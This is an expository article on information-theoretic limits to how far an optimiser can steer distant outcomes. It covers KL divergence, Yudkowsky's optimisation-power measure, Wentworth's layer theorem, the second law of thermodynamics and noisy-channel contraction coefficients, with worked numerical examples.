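# Information-theoretic limits on how far an optimiser can steer distant outcomes

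## Measuring in bits how much an optimiser changes an outcome

Information-theoretic limits on optimisation are upper bounds, in bits, on how far one system can change the probabilities of events far from it in space or time. The subject draws on information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and on a series of essays about what it means for a person, a machine or a process such as natural selection to push the world towards particular results. People who study the theory of artificial intelligence wrote most of these essays.

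When someone acts today to bring about an event next month or on another continent, money and skill limit the effect to a degree that varies from case to case. A more general limit arises because people can affect a distant event only indirectly. A person planning a party types messages and makes phone calls, which change what the guests and the caterer know, and therefore where they are that evening. In what follows, the optimiser is the system whose effect is under study, whether a person, a program or a selection process. Its direct outputs are the variables it sets itself, such as keystrokes, spoken words and motor commands.

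If we measure the planner's effect in bits, we can compare its size at the keyboard with its size at the party. The central theorem is that, for a particular way of measuring effects, the effect at the party can never be larger than the effect at the keyboard.

### Comparing two distributions

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Measuring an optimiser's effect requires two distributions. The reference distribution gives the probability of each outcome without the optimiser, or with a chosen baseline in its place, and the optimised distribution gives the probabilities when the optimiser acts. People disagree about which baseline is right, but the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

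John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, illustrated this measure in 2022 with a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the downward side, again with equal chances. This halves the number of possible slots twice, from 16 to 8 and then to 4, so the person has applied two bits of optimisation.

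Counting halvings works only when the remaining outcomes are all equally likely. The general formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Here P is the optimised distribution, Q is the reference distribution, and the sum runs over every outcome x that P allows. The sum is the average of the base-2 logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), with each outcome weighted by P(x). In the marble's case, the probability of each of the four slots has gone from 1/16 to 1/4, so every ratio is 4, every logarithm is 2, and the average is 2 bits. "Bits of optimisation" will mean the KL divergence of a variable's optimised distribution from its reference distribution.

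The formula also applies when the optimiser sometimes fails. Suppose the person tilts the box carelessly, and the marble lands in one of the four downward slots only nine times in ten and otherwise lands anywhere among the other 12. Each favoured slot now has probability 0.225, which is 3.6 times its reference value, and each of the others has about 0.0083, or 0.13 times its reference value. The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.9 × 1.85 − 0.1 × 2.91, or about 1.37 bits, almost a third less than the 2 bits from a tilt that always succeeds.

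KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value also depends on which distribution is the reference. If the reference is a fair coin toss and the optimiser always lays the coin heads up, the divergence is 1 bit. If the reference is a coin that always shows heads and the optimiser tosses it fairly, the divergence is infinite, because tails has zero probability under the reference. The divergence is therefore infinite whenever an optimiser sometimes produces an outcome that the baseline never does, which is the source of much of the disagreement about baselines.

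### Yudkowsky's older measure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed scoring optimisation in bits in *Optimization* (2008), before Wentworth used KL divergence. His method ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual outcome. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction, so a fraction of one in a million gives about 20 bits. Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a car of any kind, and fewer still make one as good as a Corolla, so the Corolla scores very high even though it is not the best possible car.

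A follow-up the next month, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), explained why the score uses a logarithm. Shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's, so the improbabilities soon become too large to handle easily. Yudkowsky also interpreted the score as a measure of how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed no optimiser was present.

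MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, wrote the measure in terms of a default distribution, which plays the part of the reference:

score = −log₂ Q(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

On this version, reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes earns −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits, because the default had a one in four chance of doing at least as well. Alex Altair (2023) explains in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that each further bit halves this probability. One of Altair's examples ranks sequences of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, and two heads score 1 bit because half of all sequences do at least that well. One head scores 0.19 bits, and no heads score 0.

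Measuring optimisation in bits requires a ranking of outcomes. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. The result counts as 30 bits of optimisation if somebody wanted exactly that sequence, and as zero if nobody cared which sequence came up. Yudkowsky proposed inferring the supposed optimiser's goal from part of the evidence, then checking whether that goal predicts the rest. Altair writes of an ordering of states and avoids the word "preference", because a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater also moves up an ordering but has no preferences.

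KL divergence doesn't use a ranking of outcomes. If the person wanted the marble on the downward side and was indifferent among its four slots, both measures give 2 bits. If the person wanted it on the upward side but tilted the box the wrong way by mistake, the KL divergence is still 2 bits, because the distribution has changed by just as much, but Yudkowsky's score is zero, because all 16 slots are at least as good as where the marble ended up. The measures also differ when nothing alters the default behaviour. With eight equally likely outcomes, ranked from best to worst, the default behaviour has a KL divergence of zero from itself but an average score of about 1.09 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because fairly good outcomes often occur by chance.

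KL divergence does not depend on the optimiser's goal, which is an advantage when looking for an upper limit that holds for any goal. Suppose an optimiser guarantees that the outcome falls within some set, while leaving the relative probabilities within that set unchanged. Each outcome in the set then becomes more likely by a factor of one over the set's reference probability, so the KL divergence is exactly −log₂ of that probability. Any other way of making the set certain gives a larger KL divergence. An upper limit on KL divergence therefore also limits how improbable, under the reference distribution, a guaranteed result can be.

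Neither measure accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to include this by using utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, but did not find a measure they were satisfied with. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so it should leave the number of bits unchanged too. One candidate met this requirement by measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome, but inventing a terrible outcome that never occurs could then push anyone's score towards zero.

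The measure also leaves out effort. An exhaustive search that takes a billion years to find the best answer scores the same as a flash of insight that finds the same answer. Yudkowsky therefore separated optimisation power, which is the improbability of the result, from intelligence, which is that power relative to the resources used. The bounds in this field concern only optimisation power.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

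KL divergence compares two distributions of the same variable. When an optimiser looks at its surroundings before it acts, or when a message crosses a noisy line, one also needs to know how closely two different variables hang together. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, on average. It is itself a KL divergence. The first distribution is the actual joint distribution of the pair, and the second is the one the pair would have if the variables were unrelated but kept their individual probabilities:

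I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin repeatedly and Ben writes down each result. If Ben never makes a mistake, only two combinations occur, heads with "heads" and tails with "tails", each with probability 1/2. If his notes were unrelated to the tosses, each of these combinations would have probability 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If Ben writes down the wrong side 11% of the time, the mutual information drops to almost exactly half a bit. It drops this far because blind guessing would already be right 50% of the time, and the notes don't show which entries are wrong.

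A channel is any process that, like Ben, turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. How much information gets through depends partly on the sender. If Anna uses a coin with two heads, Ben's notes carry no information about the tosses, because every toss lands heads. Channel capacity is the most mutual information between input and output that any choice of input frequencies can give, so it doesn't depend on which frequencies the sender actually uses. For Ben's 11% error rate, the capacity is half a bit per toss, reached when heads and tails are used equally often. Shannon showed that capacity is also the highest rate at which a sender can transmit messages with as few errors as desired, given long enough messages and a suitable code.

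### Distance as a number of layers

The remaining term to define is "far away". Wentworth defines it using causal graphs, diagrams in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. Two parts of a graph are far apart when many layers lie between them. A layer is a set of variables through which all of the optimiser's influence on later variables must pass. Anyone who knew the exact state of a layer could learn nothing more about those later variables by finding out what the optimiser did.

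Wentworth had already used layers in this sense in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which compares the physical world to the game of telephone, where players pass a whispered message down a line. When someone tries to judge a toaster's temperature from the air across the room, the toaster can affect the reading only through the air in between, and each successive shell of air is a layer. In a sealed box of gas, the layers follow one another in time instead, and each is the state of all the molecules at one moment.

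Planning a party works like the box of gas. The layers can be snapshots of the state of the universe at successive moments between the planner's actions and the evening of the party. Other choices of layers would also work, and taking snapshots more often gives more layers, so the number of layers is not fixed like a distance in metres, and only their order matters. Each layer has a distribution with the planner acting and a reference distribution without the planner acting, and comparing the two gives a number of bits for that layer.

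Distance includes time as well as space, so many things that seem close to an optimiser are far from it. A program that learns by trial and error to collect rewards receives each reward after acting, through the chain of events its action set off. Bacteria that swim towards food are a harder case, because the chemicals they follow are right beside them. Wentworth replied that most such organisms are optimising their own future state, which is many layers away from their present movement.

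A common way to model an agent is to draw a boundary in the causal graph, call the arrows that leave it actions and the arrows that enter it observations, and suppose that the actions steer something. But one can draw the same boundary around a rock and say that the rock is optimising its own actions, since it always does exactly what it does. No behaviour could count against this claim, so it cannot separate agents from anything else. To avoid this problem, Wentworth proposed looking only at effects on things far from the system. A person in a messy room will quite often tidy it, whereas a room with a rock in the corner stays much as it would have been without the rock.

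Wentworth offered this as a necessary condition and left other parts of a definition open. If a person pressed buttons according to the internal state of a rock, the rock would have distant effects, but the layers do not show whether the optimiser is the rock, the person or the two together. They also do not show whether a system would still reach its target if its surroundings changed, an ability that Wentworth thought the rock also lacks.

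There is also a more technical objection, which Wentworth had raised when Adam Shimi, another researcher, first suggested that distant optimisation might be important. Any goal about a distant outcome X can be rewritten as a goal about the action A. If u(X) is the value of the outcome, one defines

u′(A) = E[ u(X) | do(A) ]

which is the average value of the outcome when the optimiser sets its action to A. Say that the party is worth 1 if it takes place and 0 if it does not, that booking the hall today gives it a 90% chance, and that waiting a week gives it 60%. Then u′ is 0.9 for booking and 0.6 for waiting. A planner who cared only about u′, and had never thought about parties, would make the same choice. Dynamic programming is the method of doing this one layer at a time, starting at the outcome: each state of a layer gets the average value of what follows from it, and the values work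 their way back until they reach the actions. If every distant goal is equivalent to a nearby one, the line between the planner and the rock seems to vanish again.

Wentworth answered that every distant goal yields a goal about actions, but not every goal about actions comes from a distant goal. The formula implies that if booking by phone and booking by email give the same probabilities for how the party turns out, every goal that concerns only the party must value them equally, so a preference for the phone itself has no distant counterpart. The rock's supposed goal is of this kind, since it ranks one exact pattern of jostling molecules above all the others, although the choice among them makes next to no difference to the room. Shimi remembered a similar intuition from their discussions, that there are more ways to optimise something nearby than to optimise a specific thing far away.

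This answers the objection, but Wentworth acknowledged that it does not prove that some systems optimise at a distance while others do not. The definition of u′ does not help prove this, because it describes what an optimiser might value rather than how much it can change. To measure how much it can change, one has to follow the two distributions outward from the direct outputs, layer by layer, and compare the bits.

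## The view that direct outputs cap distant effects

An optimiser cannot have more bits of effect on an event than on its own direct outputs, however long the chain from optimiser to event. Wentworth proved this shortly after describing layers in *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), published under the pen name johnswentworth. The proof is a few lines long and works for any reference distribution.

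### The theorem and its proof

Call the direct outputs M₀ and the layers M₁, M₂ and so on, in order of distance, and let D(Mᵢ) stand for the KL divergence of the optimised distribution P from the reference distribution Q at layer Mᵢ. The theorem is

D(M₀) ≥ D(M₁) ≥ D(M₂) ≥ …

Wentworth assumed that the optimiser is the only thing that differs between the two distributions. Once we know the state of one layer, the next layer should then have the same probabilities whether or not the optimiser acted:

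P(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) = Q(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)

For example, a party planner who emails a caterer changes which emails the caterer receives, but not how the caterer responds to any particular email.

The proof also needs the chain rule for KL divergence. The probability of a pair (x, y) is the probability of x times the probability of y given x, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

log₂ [ P(x,y) / Q(x,y) ] = log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ] + log₂ [ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ]

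Averaging both sides under P gives the rule:

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y | X)

The last term is the divergence between the two distributions of Y given each value of X, averaged with weights P(x).

Wentworth applied this rule to two adjacent layers twice, starting once from the nearer layer and once from the farther one:

1. D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)
2. D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) = 0, so D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ)
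3. D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)
4. D(Mᵢ) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁) ≥ D(Mᵢ₊₁)

Line 2 follows from the assumption, because every ratio of conditional probabilities is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Line 4 follows from setting the two expansions equal, because a KL divergence is never negative. (The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1. Putting t = Q(x)/P(x) and averaging under P shows that −D is at most 0.) Repeating the argument for each pair of adjacent layers gives the chain of inequalities. The rule that turns one layer into the next may change from step to step, as *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) points out.

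Suppose the planner can send the caterer one of four messages, each with a reference probability of 1/4, and always sends the first. The planner then has 2 bits of effect on the message. Only the first and second messages lead the caterer to bring a cake, so the planner raises the probability of a cake from 1/2 under the reference to 1, which is 1 bit of effect on the cake.

The missing bit is the term D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁) in line 4. Someone who sees the cake and knows how the planner behaves can be certain that the planner sent the first message. Under the reference, the first and second messages would be equally likely. The divergence between those two states of knowledge is 1 bit. The caterer treats the two messages alike, so the planner's choice between them has no effect on the cake. If each message had led to a different dish, all 2 bits would have been preserved. Bits are also lost to noise,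 at a rate that depends on how noisy each step is.

The result is easier to see if we think of the bits as evidence. Cover, in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, describes KL divergence as the expected logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how well observations distinguish two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the optimiser acted and that it did not. Anyone who knows the state of one layer could simulate the next by drawing at random from its known probabilities given that state. The next layer therefore can't contain evidence about the optimiser that the present layer lacks.

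### The second law of thermodynamics

Leon Lang, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, commented that Wentworth had re-proved a known result. Chapter 4.4 of *Elements of Information Theory*, a textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, uses the result to derive a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Wentworth had assumed that somebody must have proved it before. Cover's article contains the same proof, with the same two expansions, and lists earlier versions going back to a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback.

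By the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy in Shannon's sense is

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

and it measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible states. If there are m states and all are equally likely, H is log₂ m, its highest possible value. With this uniform distribution as the reference, the KL divergence is the amount by which entropy falls short of the maximum:

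D = log₂ m − H

If the reference distribution stays uniform as time passes, a falling D means a rising H.

After a successful tilt, the marble in the box with 16 slots has an entropy of 2 bits, which is 2 bits short of the maximum. Suppose someone carries the box about, and each jolt is as likely to knock the marble from one slot to another as to knock it back. If the marble were equally likely to be in any slot, the jolts would leave it equally likely to be in any slot. The theorem therefore implies that the entropy of the tilted marble can only rise from 2 bits towards 4.

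Cover asked whether the second law is specific to physics or a common property of random processes. He studied Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, and found that entropy rises from every starting distribution only if the process leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. Otherwise, entropy can fall. For example, if the box is on a slope and someone keeps tapping it, a marble that starts in a random slot, with 4 bits of entropy, will tend to end up near the lower end, where its entropy is less.

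KL divergence doesn't have this exception. If two people put marbles into identical boxes on the same slope according to different probabilities, a tap never moves the two distributions further apart. Cover therefore proposed that the general form of the second law for Markov chains is that relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) decreases. The version about entropy is the special case where the reference distribution is uniform. The distribution over the world's states without the planner is rarely uniform, so Wentworth's theorem needs the general form.

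The underlying principle, called the data-processing inequality, is that passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them. *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Merhav, 2010) connects the entropy version, known in physics as Boltzmann's H-theorem, with a wider group of data-processing theorems that Zakai and Ziv published in the 1970s.

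Lang concluded from the connection that if an optimiser's goal is only to produce order, in the sense of low entropy, one should expect the effect to disappear with time, as a tidy room becomes untidy. The chain theorem alone shows only that the effect cannot increase, which is compatible with an effect that never fades.

### What the layers have to do

Lang also thought that Wentworth had left out an assumption. In the diagram accompanying the proof, some arrows ran backwards, from later layers to earlier ones. Lang considered the extreme case of an output M₀ that affects M₂, which then affects M₁. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of M₂ given M₁ depend on the prior probability of each state of M₂, which the optimiser has changed. The conditional probabilities that line 2 of the proof treats as equal can therefore differ. Lang suggested a stricter rule that would be enough, requiring every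 variable in a layer to come later in the causal order than every variable in the layer before it.

Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows should not matter. A chain can describe the same probabilities with all its arrows reversed, and given any layer, what comes before it is independent of what comes after.

The point about reversing arrows does not answer Lang. Cover had discussed the same difficulty as a puzzle about time. Although a Markov chain run backwards is still a Markov chain, the proof does not show that the divergence also decreases towards the past, because the reversed chains for P and Q have different transition probabilities.

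Wentworth's other point, that layers separate, does answer the objection, and a short calculation shows how much separation the proof needs. It is enough that each layer makes the next one independent of the optimiser's output, as the definition of a layer already requires. Let K(mᵢ | a) be the probability that layer Mᵢ is in state mᵢ when the optimiser's output is a, and let T(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ) be the probability of the next layer's state. By the condition, T does not depend on a. Then

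P(mᵢ, mᵢ₊₁) = Σₐ P(a) K(mᵢ | a) T(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ) = P(mᵢ) T(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ)

The same calculation with Q in place of P gives Q(mᵢ) T(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ). Dividing the first result by P(mᵢ) and the second by Q(mᵢ) leaves T(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ) in both cases, so the conditional probabilities are equal, as line 2 requires.

This condition allows some backward arrows. Suppose the planner's email affects an entry in the caterer's order book, the entry affects what the driver loads into the van, and the driver writes a delivery note about the load. If the first layer consists of the order book and the delivery note, and the second consists of the load, then an arrow runs backwards from the load to the note, which breaks Lang's stricter rule. But the theorem still holds, because anyone who has read both the order book and the note would learn nothing more about the load from the email.

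Lang gave no numerical case in which the theorem fails, but there is a simple one. A planner always chooses the first of two halls, each with a reference probability of 1/2. During a party in that hall, a guest tosses a fair coin. If the coin is M₁ and the hall is M₂, the bits from M₀ onwards are 1, 0 and 1, so they increase from M₁ to M₂. The toss gives no information about the hall, so it does not separate the hall from the planner's choice. By Wentworth's definition, the coin is not a layer between the choice and the hall, because the planner's influence on the hall doesn't pass through it. Lang was therefore right that a diagram with its layers in the wrong order can break the step-by-step result, and Wentworth was right that genuine layers cannot.

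Even with the layers in the wrong order, the hall never gets more than the 1 bit that the planner applied at the keyboard. This holds in general because M₀ itself can serve as the nearer layer, with any later variable as the farther one. Somebody who already knows M₀ learns nothing from being told it, so the condition is satisfied automatically. The limit set by the direct outputs therefore holds however the layers are chosen, as long as the rest of the world responds to each output with the same probabilities under P and Q.

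*Abstract Markov Random Fields* (Lang, de Mulatier and colleagues, 2024) later listed the theorem's full conditions: the variables form a Markov chain under both distributions, the transition probabilities are equal wherever the earlier state has positive probability under P, and anything impossible under Q has zero probability under P. Without the last condition, D(M₀) is infinite, so the theorem is still true but sets no limit.

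Lang asked what happens to the diagram if an action alters the inner workings of another agent. For instance, a planner might persuade the caterer to accept every future order without checking it, and the caterer would then respond differently to the same email. The theorem can still apply if the layer includes the caterer's state of mind, because a persuaded caterer and an unpersuaded one are then different states of the layer. A snapshot of the whole universe includes that state of mind, but a record of emails and orders leaves it out. Cover similarly warns that lumping the states of a Markov chain together can destroy the Markov property. If the layers are too coarse, the number of bits might rise from one layer to the next, though never above D(M₀).

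Another reader suggested that a second optimiser downstream could add bits to the first one's total. In the reader's example, a machine receives a whole number, divides it by 4 if it is small and by 2 if it is large, and rounds up. To make this exact, suppose the reference distribution is uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to 128, and the machine counts numbers up to 64 as small. An upstream optimiser keeps the number to at most 64, which is 1 bit. The machine then reduces 64 possibilities to 16, which looks like 2 more bits, compared with only 1 bit for the larger numbers.

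The total at the machine's output is still 1 bit. Under the reference, the machine produces each number from 1 to 16 with probability 1/32, and each number from 33 to 64 with probability 1/64. When the optimiser acts, the machine produces each number from 1 to 16 with probability 1/16, twice the reference probability, so the divergence is 1 bit. The machine is present under both distributions, so its own work doesn't count towards the optimiser's total. Wentworth gave the same answer in general terms when somebody asked about optimisation in the intermediate steps.

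The condition excludes a planner who checks the weather forecast before choosing a hall. The planner's choice is then correlated with whether it will rain, so the probability of a wet party given that choice differs from what it would be if the planner had ignored the forecast. Optimisers that observe their surroundings need separate theorems.

### From bits to the probability of an event

To find out what a budget of bits allows, pick an event, such as the party taking place on time. Let p be its probability with the optimiser acting and q its probability under the reference. Recording only whether the event happened, and ignoring everything else about the outcome, is one more step of processing, so it cannot increase the divergence. With a budget of B bits at the direct outputs,

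p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ B

The left-hand side is the binary KL divergence, meaning the divergence between two distributions that have only two outcomes.

Suppose B is 10 bits. If the optimiser makes the event certain, p is 1 and the formula reduces to log₂(1/q) ≤ 10, so q must be at least 1 in 1,024. The optimiser cannot guarantee an event that would otherwise have been less likely than that. The same limit applies to preventing an event, since that means guaranteeing its opposite. The optimiser might be able to prevent something that would otherwise happen 1,023 times in 1,024, but nothing more likely than that.

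An optimiser that is content with an even chance has much more room. At p = 1/2 the formula becomes q(1 − q) ≥ 2⁻²², so q can be as low as about 2⁻²², or 1 in 4 million. At p = 0.01 it can be as low as about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁸, which as a decimal has more than 300 zeros after the point. For small values of q there is a convenient approximation:

log₂(1/q) ≈ (B + h(p)) / p

Here h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and it is never more than 1 bit. Dividing by p makes the limit weak when success is unlikely.

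KL divergence is an average, so a small budget can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare event. For example, a person's reference behaviour might be to type 1,008 random binary digits. If they instead type one particular sequence 1% of the time and random digits otherwise, that sequence becomes about 2¹⁰⁰¹ times as likely, but it adds only about 10 bits to the average because they do this so rarely. If the sequence is a password that opens a vault, those 10 bits raise the chance of opening it from practically zero to 1%. A 10-bit budget would therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about a 1% chance of disaster.

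For budgets well below 1 bit, Pinsker's inequality is more useful. In the form that van Erven and Harremoës (2012) give in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, it implies that no event's probability can change by more than √(D/2), where D is the divergence between the two distributions in nats. A hundredth of a bit is about 0.0069 nats, so an optimiser with that budget cannot change any event's probability by more than about 6 percentage points. At 10 bits the formula gives a number greater than 1, so it does not limit the change.

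### A limit that covers every event

The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome:

D_max(P‖Q) = log₂ maxₓ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The careless tilt of the marble's box made the favoured slots 3.6 times as likely, so its max-divergence is log₂ 3.6, or about 1.85 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 1.37 bits. For the typist who occasionally enters the password, the max-divergence is about 1,001 bits and the KL divergence is about 10 bits.

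If the max-divergence at the direct outputs is B, then P(a) is at most 2ᴮ × Q(a) for every output a. The probability of a distant event E is the sum, over all outputs, of the probability of each output times the probability that E follows from it. Therefore

P(E) = Σₐ P(a) K(E | a) ≤ 2ᴮ Σₐ Q(a) K(E | a) = 2ᴮ Q(E)

The optimiser cannot make any event more than 2ᴮ times as likely, whether the event is common or rare.

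| Probability with the optimiser | Lowest reference probability if the KL divergence is 10 bits | Lowest reference probability if the max-divergence is 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 3,200 | about 1 in 1,140 |
| 0.5 | about 2⁻²² | 1 in 2,048 |
| 0.1 | about 2⁻¹⁰⁵ | 1 in 10,240 |
| 0.01 | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁸ | 1 in 102,400 |

Van Erven and Harremoës treat both quantities as Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order. KL divergence has order 1 and max-divergence has infinite order. The data-processing inequality holds at every order from zero to infinity, and the divergence never falls as the order rises, so a limit of 10 bits on max-divergence is stricter than a limit of 10 bits on KL divergence. They also show that the smallest divergence needed to guarantee an event E is −log₂ Q(E) at every order, which is why the first row of the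 table has the same figure twice.

### An hour in an online game

One of Wentworth's readers tested the theorem on a multiplayer online game. Suppose the game accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second, each recording whether a key is pressed, and a player has an hour to bring about something absurd, such as every character dying at once. The player can make 36 million inputs in that time. If the reference is to press keys at random, each complete sequence of inputs has a probability of 2^(-36,000,000). The reader concluded that the player cannot guarantee any outcome that would have been less likely than this under random key presses, and Wentworth agreed.

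One can reach the same conclusion here without the theorem. Whatever sequence the player chooses, random key-pressing would have produced it with that probability, and the same consequences would have followed. This argument assumes that the player chooses the whole sequence in advance, because a player who watches the screen is an optimiser that observes. It also assumes that random key-pressing is the right reference. The commenter tgbrooks, in *All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies*, objected that an absent player would send only zeros, and that the divergence from that reference could be arbitrarily large.

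With the random reference, neither the KL divergence nor the max-divergence can exceed 36 million bits, since no sequence can have a probability above 1. The player therefore cannot exceed the limit by accepting a small chance of success, as the typist did with the password. An event that the player brings about half the time must have a reference probability of at least 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰¹.

Even a limit this small excludes some ordinary tasks. A 5-megabyte photograph is a string of 40 million bits, so there are 2⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that size. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 2³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of those files can have a reference probability of 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ or more of ending up on the game's server. So for nearly every file of that size, no sequence of the player's inputs is certain to put it there within the hour.

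## The view that steering fades unless something preserves it

The chain theorem limits how much of an optimiser's effect can reach a distant event. Within that limit, how much does reach it depends on what happens at each step.

A step preserves every bit only if the new state is a sufficient statistic for telling the two distributions apart (Makur and Zheng, 2015, *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*). The new state is then as useful as the old one for judging whether the optimiser acted. This requires the ratio P(x)/Q(x) to be the same for any two old states that can lead to the same new state. The caterer who brings a cake after either of two messages breaks this condition, because the planner always sends one of them and never the other. Noise usually breaks it too, since it lets different old states lead to the same new one.

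### How much survives a noisy step

The contraction coefficient of a step is the largest fraction of a divergence that can survive it. Let K be the table of the step's transition probabilities, and let PK be the distribution that the step produces from P. Then

η_KL(K) = sup D(PK‖QK) / D(P‖Q)

where "sup" means the least upper bound over all pairs P and Q whose divergence is finite and not zero. A chain of steps preserves at most the product of their coefficients.

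Total variation has a coefficient of the same kind. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The coefficient for total variation is easier to calculate, because the mathematician Roland Dobrushin proved in 1956 that one need only compare pairs of definite starting states:

η_TV(K) = max TV( K(·|x), K(·|x′) )

The maximum is over all pairs of starting states x and x′. The formula works because the probability that P and Q share passes through the step identically and cancels out. The rest of P's probability lies on different states from the rest of Q's, and no two of those states can end up easier to tell apart than the pair that attains the maximum. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, review both coefficients and note that the one for KL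 divergence is never larger than the one for total variation.

If a step copies a bit but flips it with probability 0.1, a 1 arrives as a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 arrives as a 1 with probability 0.1, so Dobrushin's formula gives 0.8. The KL coefficient of a step that flips with probability δ is (1 − 2δ)², which is 0.64 here. It is a square because the KL divergence between two nearly equal distributions grows with the square of their difference. If a bit is 1 with probability ½ + ε and the reference is a fair coin, the divergence is about 2.9ε² bits. The step reduces ε to 0.8ε, which multiplies the divergence by 0.64. At most 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%, of the divergence remains after ten such steps.

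Large divergences shrink faster than this at first. If an optimiser always sets the bit to 1, and the reference is a fair coin, its effect starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.53 bits after one step and about 0.008 after ten. The bit is then 1 with probability 0.554, so the optimiser's advantage over the coin has fallen from 50 percentage points to 5.4. About 11% of the effect is left when measured in total variation, compared with about 0.8% in KL divergence.

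Polyanskiy and Wu also show that a step's KL coefficient is at most η exactly when the step passes on no more information about anything upstream than an erasure channel that delivers its input intact with probability η and otherwise delivers a blank. The flipping step therefore passes on no more than an erasure channel that delivers its input 64% of the time.

Max-divergence, the stricter measure that limits every event at once, can fade much more slowly. Vandenbroucque, Esposito and Gastpar (2026), in *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels*, derived a formula for its coefficient:

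η_∞(K) = max [ 1 − min K(y|x′) / K(y|x) ]

The maximum runs over pairs of starting states, and the minimum over the outputs y that are possible from x. One flipping step gives 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89. Ten steps are equivalent to a single step that flips with probability 0.446. The formula then gives 0.19, compared with 0.012 for KL divergence.

Some noise doesn't reduce the max-divergence. If the line between the password typist and the vault drops one message in ten, the probability that the password arrives falls by a tenth under both distributions, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same. Vandenbroucque and colleagues prove that the coefficient for max-divergence is 1 whenever some output is possible from one starting state and impossible from another. For KL divergence, it is 1 only if two starting states have no possible output in common.

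All of these coefficients assume the worst about both the optimised distribution P and the reference distribution Q. If Q is known, taking the largest ratio over P alone often gives a smaller number. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (George, Zheng and Bansal, 2024) applies this to a step that repeats indefinitely, with the distribution that the step leaves unchanged as Q. KL divergence and many related divergences eventually shrink at a rate set by the coefficient for the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q, and this coefficient can be computed efficiently. Vandenbroucque and colleagues found the same long-run rate for Rényi divergences of every positive finite order, provided that the chain converges to Q and has the same statistics when run backwards. Max-divergence, which has infinite order, can shrink more slowly. In the flipping example, each step eventually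 multiplies it by 0.8 instead of 0.64.

How much survives also depends on the state that the optimiser chooses. Jadhav (2026), in *Retention Profiles and KL Contraction Bounds in Finite Markov Chains*, calculates, for each state, the fraction of the divergence left after one step if the optimiser makes that state certain:

r(x) = D( K(·|x) ‖ π ) / log(1/π(x))

Here π is the distribution that the step leaves unchanged. Suppose one of the 16 slots in the marble's box is a pit that is hard to enter and hard to leave. A jolt leaves a marble in the pit 99% of the time and otherwise throws it into a random other slot. A marble in any other slot has a 1 in 1,500 chance of falling into the pit at each jolt, and otherwise lands in one of the 15 ordinary slots at random. These jolts leave the uniform distribution unchanged, so π is uniform and placing the marble in any chosen slot takes 4 bits. After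 one jolt, about 97% of the 4 bits remain if the marble started in the pit, and about 2% if it started anywhere else.

### Several routes at once

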